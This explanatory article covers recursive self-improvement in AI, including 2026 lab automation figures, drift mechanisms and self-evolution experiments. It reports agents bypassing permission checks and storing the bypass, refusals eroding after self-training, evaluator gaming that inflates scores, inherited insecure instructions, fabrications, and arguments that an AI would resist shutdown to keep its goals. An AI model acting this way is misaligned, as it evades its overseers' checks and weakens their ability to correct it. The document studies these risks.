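# Ethical and Safety Concerns about Recursive Self-Improvement in AI

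## What recursive self-improvement is and which worries are specific to it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved system then does the same. The successor may be a modified copy or a newly trained model. For decades, RSI was mostly a subject of speculation about the far future. By 2026, the leading AI companies were using their own models for a large share of the work of making new ones, and two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had begun to publish figures on the size of that share.

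Critics of RSI worry that a system that keeps changing may change in ways nobody intended. The people responsible for it may stop understanding it, or may need longer to correct a mistake than the system needs to build on it. A few companies could gain control of the technology, or humans could lose control of it altogether. Some of these worries would apply to any very capable AI, however it was developed, while others arise only because AI is doing the building. The distinction matters in practice because limits on self-improvement can only address the problems that self-improvement causes.

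### Good's argument and its proviso

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The phrase now means rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI improving AI, with years of progress squeezed into months or less. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that Good's conclusion depends on this process repeating, with each machine designing a successor that is better at designing machines as well as at everything else.

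Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument gives a reason to expect that a machine good at design will produce one that is better at design, but no reason to expect that docility will carry over. Someone has to build docility into each new machine and check that it is there.

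Good's machine starts out above the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, later described what he named "seed AI", a program that may begin well below human ability but can become more capable by understanding and modifying its own architecture. Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's writing from 2001.

### Three things under one name

A seed AI is a program that edits its own code and then runs the edited version, which makes the next edit. One small example is the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a language model wrapped in code that decides when to call the model and which tools to give it. The agent revises this wrapping code but not the language model. Its developers report that these revisions raise its benchmark scores.

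People also use the term RSI for a system that builds a successor. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, defines it as an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The old model is separate from the new one and still exists when training ends, so people can in principle compare the two, and can keep the old one if they dislike what they find.

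The loosest use of the term covers AI taking over the work of an AI laboratory, or automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. It counts any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development as "automated AI R&D", including an engineer asking a chatbot to fix a bug. In this sense, the laboratory as a whole improves, including its staff and chips as well as its models. Toner and colleagues write that some observers see this as a mundane change of tools, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets, while others see the early stages of Good's feedback loop.

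Whether RSI has begun therefore depends largely on how the term is defined. Ord uses it very broadly, whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. By his definition, it began years ago. He mentions researchers who used AI to find better training algorithms in 2016 and a faster way of multiplying matrices in 2022. By Anthropic's definition, it has not happened yet, though the two do not disagree about any of the facts.

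### What lasts, what may change, and who runs the loop

It is better to describe a system by how much of the self-improvement loop it contains. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes three dimensions. *Persistence* is how long a change continues to have effects, from a single session to all later versions. *Mutable scope* is what the system may change, from its answers, through its stored notes and internal parameters, to the procedures that produce and judge its changes. *Loop closure* is how far the system sets its own tasks, gathers its own feedback, and proposes, selects and commits changes without human intervention. None of these measures intelligence, and a system can be high on one and low on another. For example, a program that tunes its own instructions overnight without supervision has a closed loop but a very small scope.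 A laboratory might let AI propose changes to everything but require a person to approve each one, in which case the scope is wide but the loop is not fully closed.

Gong and colleagues also write out one round of improvement in symbols, and the notation is useful because it shows where the important line falls. The state of the system at round *t* is

Sₜ = (Bₜ, Aₜ, θₜ)

where B is the computing substrate, A is whatever the system has stored for later use (memories, skills, tools, workflows), and θ is the set of numbers inside the model that training adjusts. An updater, U, draws on recent experience to generate candidate changes. An evaluator, J, which may be a test, a score or another model acting as judge, guides the choice of one of them, Δₜ. The system then commits it:

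Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ)

An accepted change that lasts into later use is an update. The equation implies only that an update passed whatever test J applied, not that it makes the system better, let alone safer. U and J are outside S. As long as people write and maintain them, people control the rule for changing the system, even if the system itself changes a great deal. That stops being true once the system starts to revise U or J as well.

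This gives three forms of improvement:

- **Local improvement** happens within one session and leaves nothing behind. A language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one, and the next user meets the same model as before.
- **Lasting adaptation** carries a change into later use. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves the pieces of code that worked as skills and calls on them in later tasks. (An agent is a program built around a model that acts over many steps rather than answering once.)
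- **Recursive development** changes the procedures that generate, judge or admit later updates. In a method called Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model under training also scores the answers on which it will train next, so each round of training alters the judge of the following round.

Lasting adaptation is not always easy to distinguish from recursive development. The Self-Improving Coding Agent makes lasting changes, but Gong and colleagues note that whether its development is recursive depends on whether those changes affect how it makes later ones. A higher benchmark score does not show whether they do, or whether the agent is as safe as it was. Gong and colleagues list six forms that risk can take when changes persist, from shifting priorities to flaws that pass to successors.

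### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Most of what outsiders know about automation inside AI laboratories comes from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic reports that its model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic regards the 80% figure as conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and some of the remainder is also machine-generated. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

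In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a newer figure meant to measure research as a whole. According to the fullest press account, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

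"Leads" is a strong word for what AL4 describes, because a human research leader chooses the problem, and at AL4 someone else has already chosen it. The measurement is also uncertain. Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the method, but the exact level is less reliable.

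In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI had set this goal itself and judged by its own measurements that it had met it. Its research staff were by then running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Its target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

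Both companies say that people still set the direction, and their data support this reasonably well. At OpenAI, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Anthropic gives more detailed evidence from a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small model and is asked to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But people set the test's goal and measure of success in advance.

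Anthropic also tested how well its models choose the next step in an open investigation. It collected 129 cases in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed the models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But these cases included only the researchers' mistakes. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

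In November 2026, METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of a visit to Anthropic that lasted about eleven weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Anthropic staff told METR that they worked mainly with AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet driving research forward.

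A doubling is much less than the speedup of up to twelvefold that Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence. One reason for the gap is that people answer such polls carelessly. Another is that the slowest parts of a process limit how much the whole can speed up. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly, the whole would still go at most ten times faster. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become such a bottleneck.

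METR's study is the best check available on the companies' own claims, but outsiders cannot verify it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He argued, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

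In Gong and colleagues' terms, the laboratories of late 2026 scored high on persistence, since a new model keeps whatever went into it, and fairly high on scope, since AI was both writing training code and reviewing code. The loop was not fully closed, because people still chose the problems and decided what to train and release.

### A test for worries specific to the process

A worry is specific to recursive self-improvement (RSI) if it would disappear had people slowly built a system with the same abilities as the self-improved one, making and checking every change themselves. If the worry would remain in full, it is about capable AI in general.

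The thought experiment changes both the builder and the pace because RSI changes both. Toner and colleagues say that automating AI research could raise the risks of AI by reducing people's ability to understand and control the research, and by reducing the time they have to respond to its results. A worry about RSI can depend on either of these, so it helps to specify which.

Recursive self-improvement can pass flaws from one model to the next. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same unsafe workaround, which is to finish a task by bypassing a permission check. One agent uses it once and keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score for finishing the task, and uses the skill again. Developers then train a new model on records of that agent's work, and the new model learns the same workaround. Both agents made the same initial mistake,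 but the second agent's became an inherited flaw because the system stored it, the evaluator rewarded it and the new model was trained on it.

People also pass on flaws when they build systems. Programmers copy old bugs into new software, and a human team can easily train a new model on bad data. The worry specific to RSI is that a flaw in one system can affect the judgement of the builder of the next. This does not happen when people do the building. An engineer whose program bypasses permission checks does not come to approve of bypassing them as a result. Under RSI, the flawed system helps to write its successor and perhaps to grade it, so the flaw can affect both the work and its inspection. Slower progress alone would not remove this danger, although it would give people more chances to notice it.

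Ord adds a version in which a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupts all the AIs that come after it. An AI is aligned when it pursues what its developers, or people at large, want it to pursue. Such corruption would be impossible if people did the building, because no AI would then have access to the next one. Anthropic raises the unintended version as one possible future, in which the rare misalignment found in today's models compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

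It is unclear how likely any of this is. The story of the two coding agents is an illustration, and Anthropic presents its scenario alongside a hopeful one in which the models solve the problem themselves. Gong and colleagues warn that similar failures in several descendants do not prove inheritance, since the failures may share some other cause. The test shows that inherited flaws are a worry about RSI, but not that they are common.

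The risk of misuse is not specific to recursive self-improvement. It depends on what a system can do and who can get access to it, regardless of how the system was built. A model that can help someone break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon would be just as useful to an attacker if human engineers had built it over thirty years.

RSI can still make misuse worse. Toner and colleagues list misuse among the risks that faster progress would aggravate, because people would have less time to notice a dangerous capability and prepare for it. But a ban on RSI that only delayed such a capability would give people more time to build defences without otherwise hindering attackers. People who mainly fear misuse have more reason to care about who can access models and how well likely targets are defended than about whether a human or an AI wrote the training code.

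Several worries are only partly specific to RSI. Ord fears that RSI would produce larger jumps in ability from one release to the next, and so deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. This worry depends on pace, and people who somehow worked as fast would cause the same problem. People could also build a system that resists being switched off slowly and by accident, without RSI. With RSI, such a system might help design the next one.

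## How an improving system can change in ways nobody intended

A self-improving system can become less safe without any person or machine intending it. Gong and colleagues explain this with three ideas from evolution: candidate updates differ (variation), an evaluator prefers some of them (selection), and later versions keep what it preferred (inheritance). Drift is an unintended change in goals or safety properties that builds up this way over many updates.

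### One round of improvement

Before a system commits a change, a round of improvement has two steps, which Gong and colleagues write as:

Dₜ ~ Q_U(· | Sₜ, Xₜ)

Δₜ ~ Select_J(Dₜ)

U is the updater, J is the evaluator, Dₜ is the set of candidate changes, and Xₜ is the system's recent experience. The symbol ~ means that chance plays a part. The system commits the chosen change, Δₜ, and moves from state Sₜ to Sₜ₊₁.

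The coding agent might generate two ways of finishing a repair, one that stops to ask for permission and one that bypasses the permission check. An evaluator that scores only finished repairs will rank the bypass higher. Once the agent stores the bypass as a skill, it becomes part of the new state, and records of its use enter the experience used to generate the next candidates.

The agent finished the repair and the evaluator scored that correctly, but the evaluator had no test for whether the agent had permission. This can happen without a malicious agent or a faulty measurement.

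Gong and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much of the harm comes from selection. Suppose one candidate would make the system act harmfully 10% of the time and another would do so 30% of the time. If the updater gives them equal weight, the average risk among the proposals is 20%. An evaluator that always picks the riskier one raises this to 30%, so selection adds ten percentage points. Developers can calculate this only if they also keep and test the rejected candidates. The result lets them distinguish between an updater that proposes bad changes and an evaluator that selects them, which need different repairs.

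The comparison with biology is limited because genetic mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs, whereas a model may study its own failures before proposing a change. That should make good proposals more common, but it also means that a flaw in the model can affect every proposal it makes.

### Six forms of risk

The six forms of risk on Gong and colleagues' list are:

- *Intent drift*: successive updates move a system's priorities away from its intended goals. A research agent might come to favour publishable findings over independent replication.
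- *Error accumulation*: later updates build on earlier mistakes. An inaccurate summary becomes the basis for a skill, and the skill's apparent success then makes the summary look right.
- *Experience contamination*: false, biased or hostile information gets into the material that a system stores for later. This can happen without an attacker, for example when a system records a successful strategy but leaves out the conditions that made it safe.
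- *Safety-property erosion*: updates weaken a protection that used to be reliable, even as performance improves. A model might become more capable but less consistent in refusing harmful requests.
- *Evaluator drift*: the criteria for judging updates change. A fixed evaluator with a constant bias can do similar damage, which Gong and colleagues call selection distortion.
- *Risk inheritance*: unsafe tendencies survive in skills, data or successors derived from the system, even after developers remove the original source.

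One update can produce several of these failures at once. For example, a false memory of having received permission could shift an agent's priorities and then spread through the skills the agent writes. Other failures fall outside the list. A model trained repeatedly on its own output may produce less varied output or forget how to do certain tasks, but Gong and colleagues warn against counting this as a safety failure unless it breaks a specific safety property.

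### How small losses add up

Suppose that a safety property, such as respect for permission checks, survives any one update with probability *p*. If updates are independent and nothing restores a lost property, it survives *n* updates with probability *pⁿ*. The probability that it survives 100 updates is about 0.37 if *p* = 0.99 and about 0.90 if *p* = 0.999. At *p* = 0.99, the property is more likely than not to be lost within 100 updates, though a developer who looked at one update at a time might reasonably find a 99% success rate reassuring.

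Adding a check that catches nine out of ten bad updates would raise *p* from 0.99 to 0.999. A second, equally good check whose misses are independent of the first's would raise *p* to 0.9999, and the property would then survive 100 updates with probability 0.99.

But if the second check misses exactly the same bad updates as the first, it adds nothing, and the probability that the property survives stays at 0.90. A developer who assumed the checks were independent would put the chance of having lost the property at about 1 in 100, when it was really about 1 in 10. After 1,000 updates, the developer would expect a survival probability of 0.90, but the true figure would be 0.37. Adding more checks that miss the same updates would not help.

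Checks that are themselves AI models are likely to share blind spots. Gong and colleagues point out that changing the prompt or the judge does not make an evaluation independent, since models trained on overlapping data may have the same biases. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) puts the agreement between language-model judges and human judges at about 80%, and lists known biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, and a model's own work. Five judges that all favour long answers therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, notes that a shared judge can measure improvement by its own criterion but cannot reveal a systematic error in that criterion.

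Most checks probably catch fewer than nine in ten bad updates. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small coding agent in which the ordinary tests in its code repository rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that changed its behaviour. Test suites built to catch such changes rejected 59.9% of them, and wrongly rejected 4.0% of the revisions that left behaviour alone. Not every change in behaviour is unsafe, but tests that let three-quarters of such changes through are unlikely to stop most of the unsafe ones.

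Assuming a constant *p* may also be too optimistic, because each bad update that gets through becomes part of the system's experience and can prompt more like it. On the other hand, people can sometimes find and restore a lost property, which the formula rules out.

### When the score rises and performance does not

This argument depends mostly on the evaluator, so it matters how reliable real evaluators remain when a system optimises against them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a pattern from earlier research on learned reward models. If a system optimises hard enough for an imperfect measure of quality, true quality rises for a while and then falls.

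*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that something similar can happen under very mild conditions. A program's true score is the number of test inputs on which it eventually succeeds. Testers cannot wait forever, so the measured score counts only successes within a fixed number of steps. An update that gains one fast success and loses two slow ones therefore looks like progress. The proof constructs a run in which every accepted update raises the measured score, taking it from 0 to *k*, while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. If *k* is 50, the tester sees a rise from 0 to 50 and misses a fall from 100 to 50. This can happen without an adversary, and the program need not reason about itself. The proof shows that such drift is possible, but not that it is common. Testers can remedy it with fairly little extra computation by running a quick test in each round and occasionally repeating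 it with a higher step limit. It is an open question how fast drift could grow if the system adapted to the timing of the larger tests.

Similar gaps have appeared in practice. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated loop that adjusted the training of a language model with 30 billion parameters. In later rounds, the loop found changes that raised its internal score to record highs, while the model's external score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The loop then stopped relying on the internal score. This counts in favour of automated research, but the loop could detect the problem only because it had an external score for comparison.

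*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) collects many such cases. Lee and colleagues used one model as both the system being improved and the judge. The judge's grades rose, but scores on two tests that ran and checked the output fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1. In an experiment by Wang, the system learned over 123 rounds to satisfy an evaluator but never succeeded at the target task. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* cites a robotics benchmark on which coding agents improved on the tests they could consult during development, but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 when hidden tests varied the conditions.

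An evaluator can also become less strict. Pu and colleagues cite research in which a model's reviews of code grew more favourable as the code got worse, and warn more generally that graders may become more permissive without any gain in ability. Even when the target score is accurate, other abilities can suffer. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that self-improvement methods consistently raised their target score while causing hidden losses elsewhere. It also reports that models trained on their own outputs with a simple form of reinforcement learning improved at their target task and then collapsed, although the task had not changed.

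Most of these results concern ability rather than safety, so they support the worry about drift only indirectly. They still give reason for concern, because evaluators lost track of whether programs worked, which is easier to test than honesty or respect for limits.

### Experiments on drift

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known working example of variation, selection and inheritance in a program that rewrites itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses benchmark scores instead.

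The system began with a single coding agent in an archive. In each of 80 rounds, a fixed procedure picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent analysed the logs of its benchmark run, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The resulting agent was then tested on the benchmark. The success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

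People kept a good deal of control over this loop. The underlying language model never changed, and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. A new agent entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code, because only such agents could go on modifying themselves. Neither this rule nor the choice of parents tested for safety, so an agent could in principle have lost a safety property without any penalty in selection. The researchers relied instead on human oversight and on sandboxes, which isolate a program from other systems.

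*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested directly for losses of safety. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down strategies drawn from its attempts, while its model weights stayed fixed. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful programming tasks. With the new strategies in its context, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked the agent or shown it harmful examples. Learning to fix software had apparently made it more inclined to carry out whatever task it was given.

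The researchers then added a single sentence telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. Refusals recovered to 66.9%, reversing about a quarter of the drop.

Another experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent through 100 interactions, testing its safety after every tenth. The agent behaved well until round 60, when its safety suddenly fell sharply. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. In a related test, the researchers gave seven leading models memories of past successes and failures in 40 hand-written cases. More than 60% of the time, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best record even though it went against the interests of users or the business. Without the memories, no model did so in any case.

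Losses from self-training were more gradual. Shao and colleagues tested models that had learned by setting themselves programming problems and solving them, and every one had become less safe. Safety declined bit by bit over 200 training steps, although the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level. It is difficult to design monitoring for both gradual and sudden declines, because detecting a gradual one requires comparisons with the original system over a long period, while a sudden one can begin and do harm between two inspections.

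In one surprising case, a program searched for better ways of organising a model's work. After 20 iterations aimed at improving code, the refusal rate for harmful requests had dropped from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning arrangement, which looked harmless, had the model make three separate attempts and then combined them into one answer. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request may also be the most dangerous.

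These experiments are good evidence that ordinary improvement can weaken safety, but some are weak evidence of drift. Shao and colleagues also found that eight leading models produced unsafe results in an average of 65.5% of cases when they wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one. Each of the 25 cases had only two tasks, so this shows carelessness in writing and reusing tools rather than a decline over time. AI judges, which can be biased, did much of the scoring. Harmless fine-tuning by people can also weaken a model's safety, as Gong and colleagues note, so the self-training result may not depend on the model having chosen its own training data. But in self-training no person selects the data, which removes one opportunity to add safety examples.

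The most direct evidence that later versions can inherit flaws is a 2026 experiment by Roesner and Kohno, which Pu and colleagues describe. It used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent revises both a second agent and its own method of revision. The experimenters deliberately poisoned the benchmark with tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which ordinary software would reject. The revising agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated, harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Because the poisoning was deliberate, the experiment doesn't measure how often such flaws arise by accident, but it does show that a flaw can remain after its source is removed.

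An inherited trait may also be harder to spot than a written instruction. Gong and colleagues cite work on "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on a behavioural trait through data it has generated, even though the content of the data does not express the trait. A person could read through a successor's training data and miss the problem. This work shows a possible way for dangerous goals to pass from one generation to the next, but it does not show that any have.

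The most reassuring results come from *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), which tested a way to keep a model aligned while it repeatedly revised its answers. A small language model attempted 63 tasks each in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 cycles of revision per task. A "Goal Drift Index" compared each new answer with the original, based on differences in meaning (38% of the index), the statistical distribution of answers (29%), structure (21%) and vocabulary (12%). The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 across the three areas, below the danger threshold of 0.44, while quality improved by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness.

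This result has several limitations. A run stopped as soon as its index passed the threshold, which partly explains the low averages. Sahoo and colleagues report no comparison run without their safeguards. Their cycles used prompts to request improvements, and they describe no retraining of the model. The index measures changes in answers, which improvement also produces, so it cannot separate improvement from drift. It also does not directly measure goals. Sahoo and colleagues warn that if the original model is misaligned, a comparison with it may not reveal the problem.

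The model broke none of its rules for programming or mathematics, most of which a computer can check. But it broke its rules for truthfulness 170 times, and more than half of these violations were fabrications.

### Control against creativity

Surprises are part of what makes improving systems useful, so a developer who tries to prevent them by allowing only narrow, predictable changes could lose some of that usefulness. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) contrast directed search, which optimises for a stated goal, with open-ended search, which sets up conditions for continual innovation and keeps whatever interesting things emerge. They argue that open-ended search is harder to control because the designer influences the result only indirectly. The designer has an ideal objective, such as a beneficial general intelligence, and gives the algorithm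 explicit incentives, such as rewards for survival or novelty, in the hope that they will lead there. The agents that emerge may also have incentives of their own.

The main example is biological evolution. Its only explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, yet it produced intelligent human beings. Humans do not try to maximise their number of descendants. They have desires, such as hunger and sexual desire, that used to lead fairly reliably to survival and reproduction. In a changed environment that link weakens, and people overeat or use birth control.

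Ecoffet and colleagues do not regard this as a simple failure, because much of what people value, including justice, love and creativity, would disappear if people devoted themselves to reproduction alone. An unintended change can therefore be good, but here humans are judging it from their own side. Evolution had no wishes for humans to frustrate, whereas an AI system could frustrate the wishes of its developers and of the people who have to live with it.

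Digital evolution has also produced surprises. In Tierra, a system that the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, self-copying programs compete within a shared computer memory. From one hand-written program, the system evolves parasites, which exploit other programs to reproduce, and then hyperparasites, which exploit the parasites. Nobody programmed parasitism or specifically rewarded it. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, cites a collection of anecdotes from digital evolution among the works in which he and others warned that open-ended algorithms can surprise people, though he thinks the benefits justify the work. Such anecdotes are weak evidence of how often surprises occur, since researchers retell the surprising runs and forget the dull ones, but they are better evidence that a system can produce outcomes its designer did not imagine.

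Tighter control can also hold back improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared their system with a version that had no archive and always built on the latest agent. That version did worse, because some mediocre agents later led to good ones. A rule that discards everything odd or unpromising would discard these as well. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance suited to an early version may stop working as the system changes, so the controls need constant revision.

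Still, a system can improve substantially under some limits. Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite their own code freely but did not let them change the language model, the selection rules or the sandbox, and performance on SWE-bench more than doubled. Restricting which components a system can modify seems to hinder improvement less than restricting which changes it can try. It is much less clear whether this holds for a system whose next gains would come from changing the model or the evaluator.

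### Selection for safety

Selection can spread an unsafe shortcut, but it can also eliminate one if the evaluator rejects updates that break a safety rule, however well they score otherwise. Gong and colleagues recommend this approach and compare it to how evolutionary algorithms handle constraints. In their example, a security check before the agent stores a new skill would have kept out the workaround that bypassed permissions. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* proposes a similar check, which would allow a strategy only if it caused no hidden loss in a list of protected abilities.

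Repair also changes the survival calculation. Suppose that each update destroys a safety property with probability 0.01, but that when the property is missing, each later round restores it with probability 0.10. The probability that the property is present then settles at 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, instead of falling towards zero as updates accumulate. This is a strong reason to doubt that drift must lead to disaster if it continues long enough.

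However, this works only for losses that somebody can detect. For a loss in a shared blind spot, the restoration rate is zero and the original calculation applies in full. For example, further rounds on a clean benchmark did not remove the inherited instruction to skip certificate checks, presumably because nothing in that benchmark penalised it. Even 91% may not be good enough, because a system that respects its limits nine-tenths of the time can do a great deal of damage the rest of the time, including some that no later update can reverse.

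How fast real systems lose safety properties, and how often selection restores them, are empirical questions, and the experiments so far are short. Pu and colleagues list representative studies that ran for two cycles, 15 self-edits, 20 or 40 rounds, and 100 searches. The loss of refusals in *Your Agent May Misevolve* took only three rounds, so short experiments can catch some drift, but they can easily miss slower drift. If each update had a 1% chance of destroying a safety property, an experiment of three rounds would show no loss 97% of the time, and one of 20 rounds would show none 82% of the time. An experimenter would need about 300 updates for a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once. If the chance per update were 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. Many short runs could replace one long run if every update carried the same risk, but not if the risk grows as changes accumulate.

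## Whether goals survive self-modification, and what that means for human control

A self-improving system's goals may drift as it updates itself, and then nobody knows what its successors will pursue. Keeping the same goals through every update would cause a different problem, because developers may well specify a goal wrongly at first and the system would keep their mistakes. It would also have a reason to stop people from correcting those mistakes, since a corrected system would no longer pursue the original goal.

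One possible way out of this dilemma is corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. A corrigible system could keep its goals through its own updates and still let people change them, if its corrigibility also survived the updates. Such a system is hard to describe precisely, let alone build.

A system could also have both problems in turn. Its goals may drift while it is too weak to foresee what its updates will do to them. Once it can, it may protect whatever goals it has by then, even if nobody chose them.

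### Why different goals favour the same means

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that all sufficiently intelligent systems would share certain basic "drives", whatever their purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, centered on instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal.

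Bostrom's best-known example is a factory owner who tells a powerful AI to make as many paper clips as possible. A more capable system would make more paper clips, so the AI has a reason to improve itself. A future version that cared about something else would make fewer, so the AI also has a reason to preserve its goal. If the owner unplugged the AI, it would make none, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own existence. Salib (2024) gives a more everyday example in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, where a cleaning robot finds no vacuum cleaner in the house and steals one.

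The word "drive" is a little misleading, because the argument doesn't require an AI to have feelings or urges. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, treats an AI's wants and fears as metaphors for how it would act.

The argument is about what would help a system achieve its goal, and how much it would help depends on the goal. A program that must answer one question within a minute gains little from redesigning itself or guarding its off switch. But a modest goal can still be dangerous. Salib imagines an AI whose only task is to clean the dust from one room, but which uses large shares of the world's resources to recheck its work endlessly.

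The supposed drives toward self-improvement and goal preservation can also conflict. Self-improvement helps a system achieve its goal only if the improved version still has that goal. A system that cannot be sure of this may have a reason not to improve itself.

### The argument in five premises

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they object to. The argument that RSI would lead there has five premises:

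1. Developers will build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods and can improve themselves or build successors.
2. At least one of these systems will have goals that differ from what people want.
3. For most such goals, the system would achieve more if it became more capable, kept its goals and prevented people from correcting or stopping it.
4. The system will act accordingly.
5. It will become capable enough to succeed before people can stop it.

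The conclusion can matter even if none of the premises is certain. If each premise were 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 33% likely. Refuting any one premise would rule out this route to losing control, though there might be others.

The companies' plans support the first premise, since OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated researcher. In the Lawfare podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib said that the leading laboratories were investing heavily in agents and building models to help with AI research. It is less certain that one system would do all this in pursuit of one lasting goal.

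Arguments for the second premise usually start from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of ability is compatible with any goal. The thesis implies only that a very capable system could have bad goals. To conclude that such a system probably will have them, we also need evidence that alignment is hard.

Some of that evidence comes from badly specified goals. Salib describes AIs that learned to play video games, lost points when they were "killed", and found ways to crash the game just before they lost. When he wrote, the AI company DeepMind had a list of 83 similar failures.

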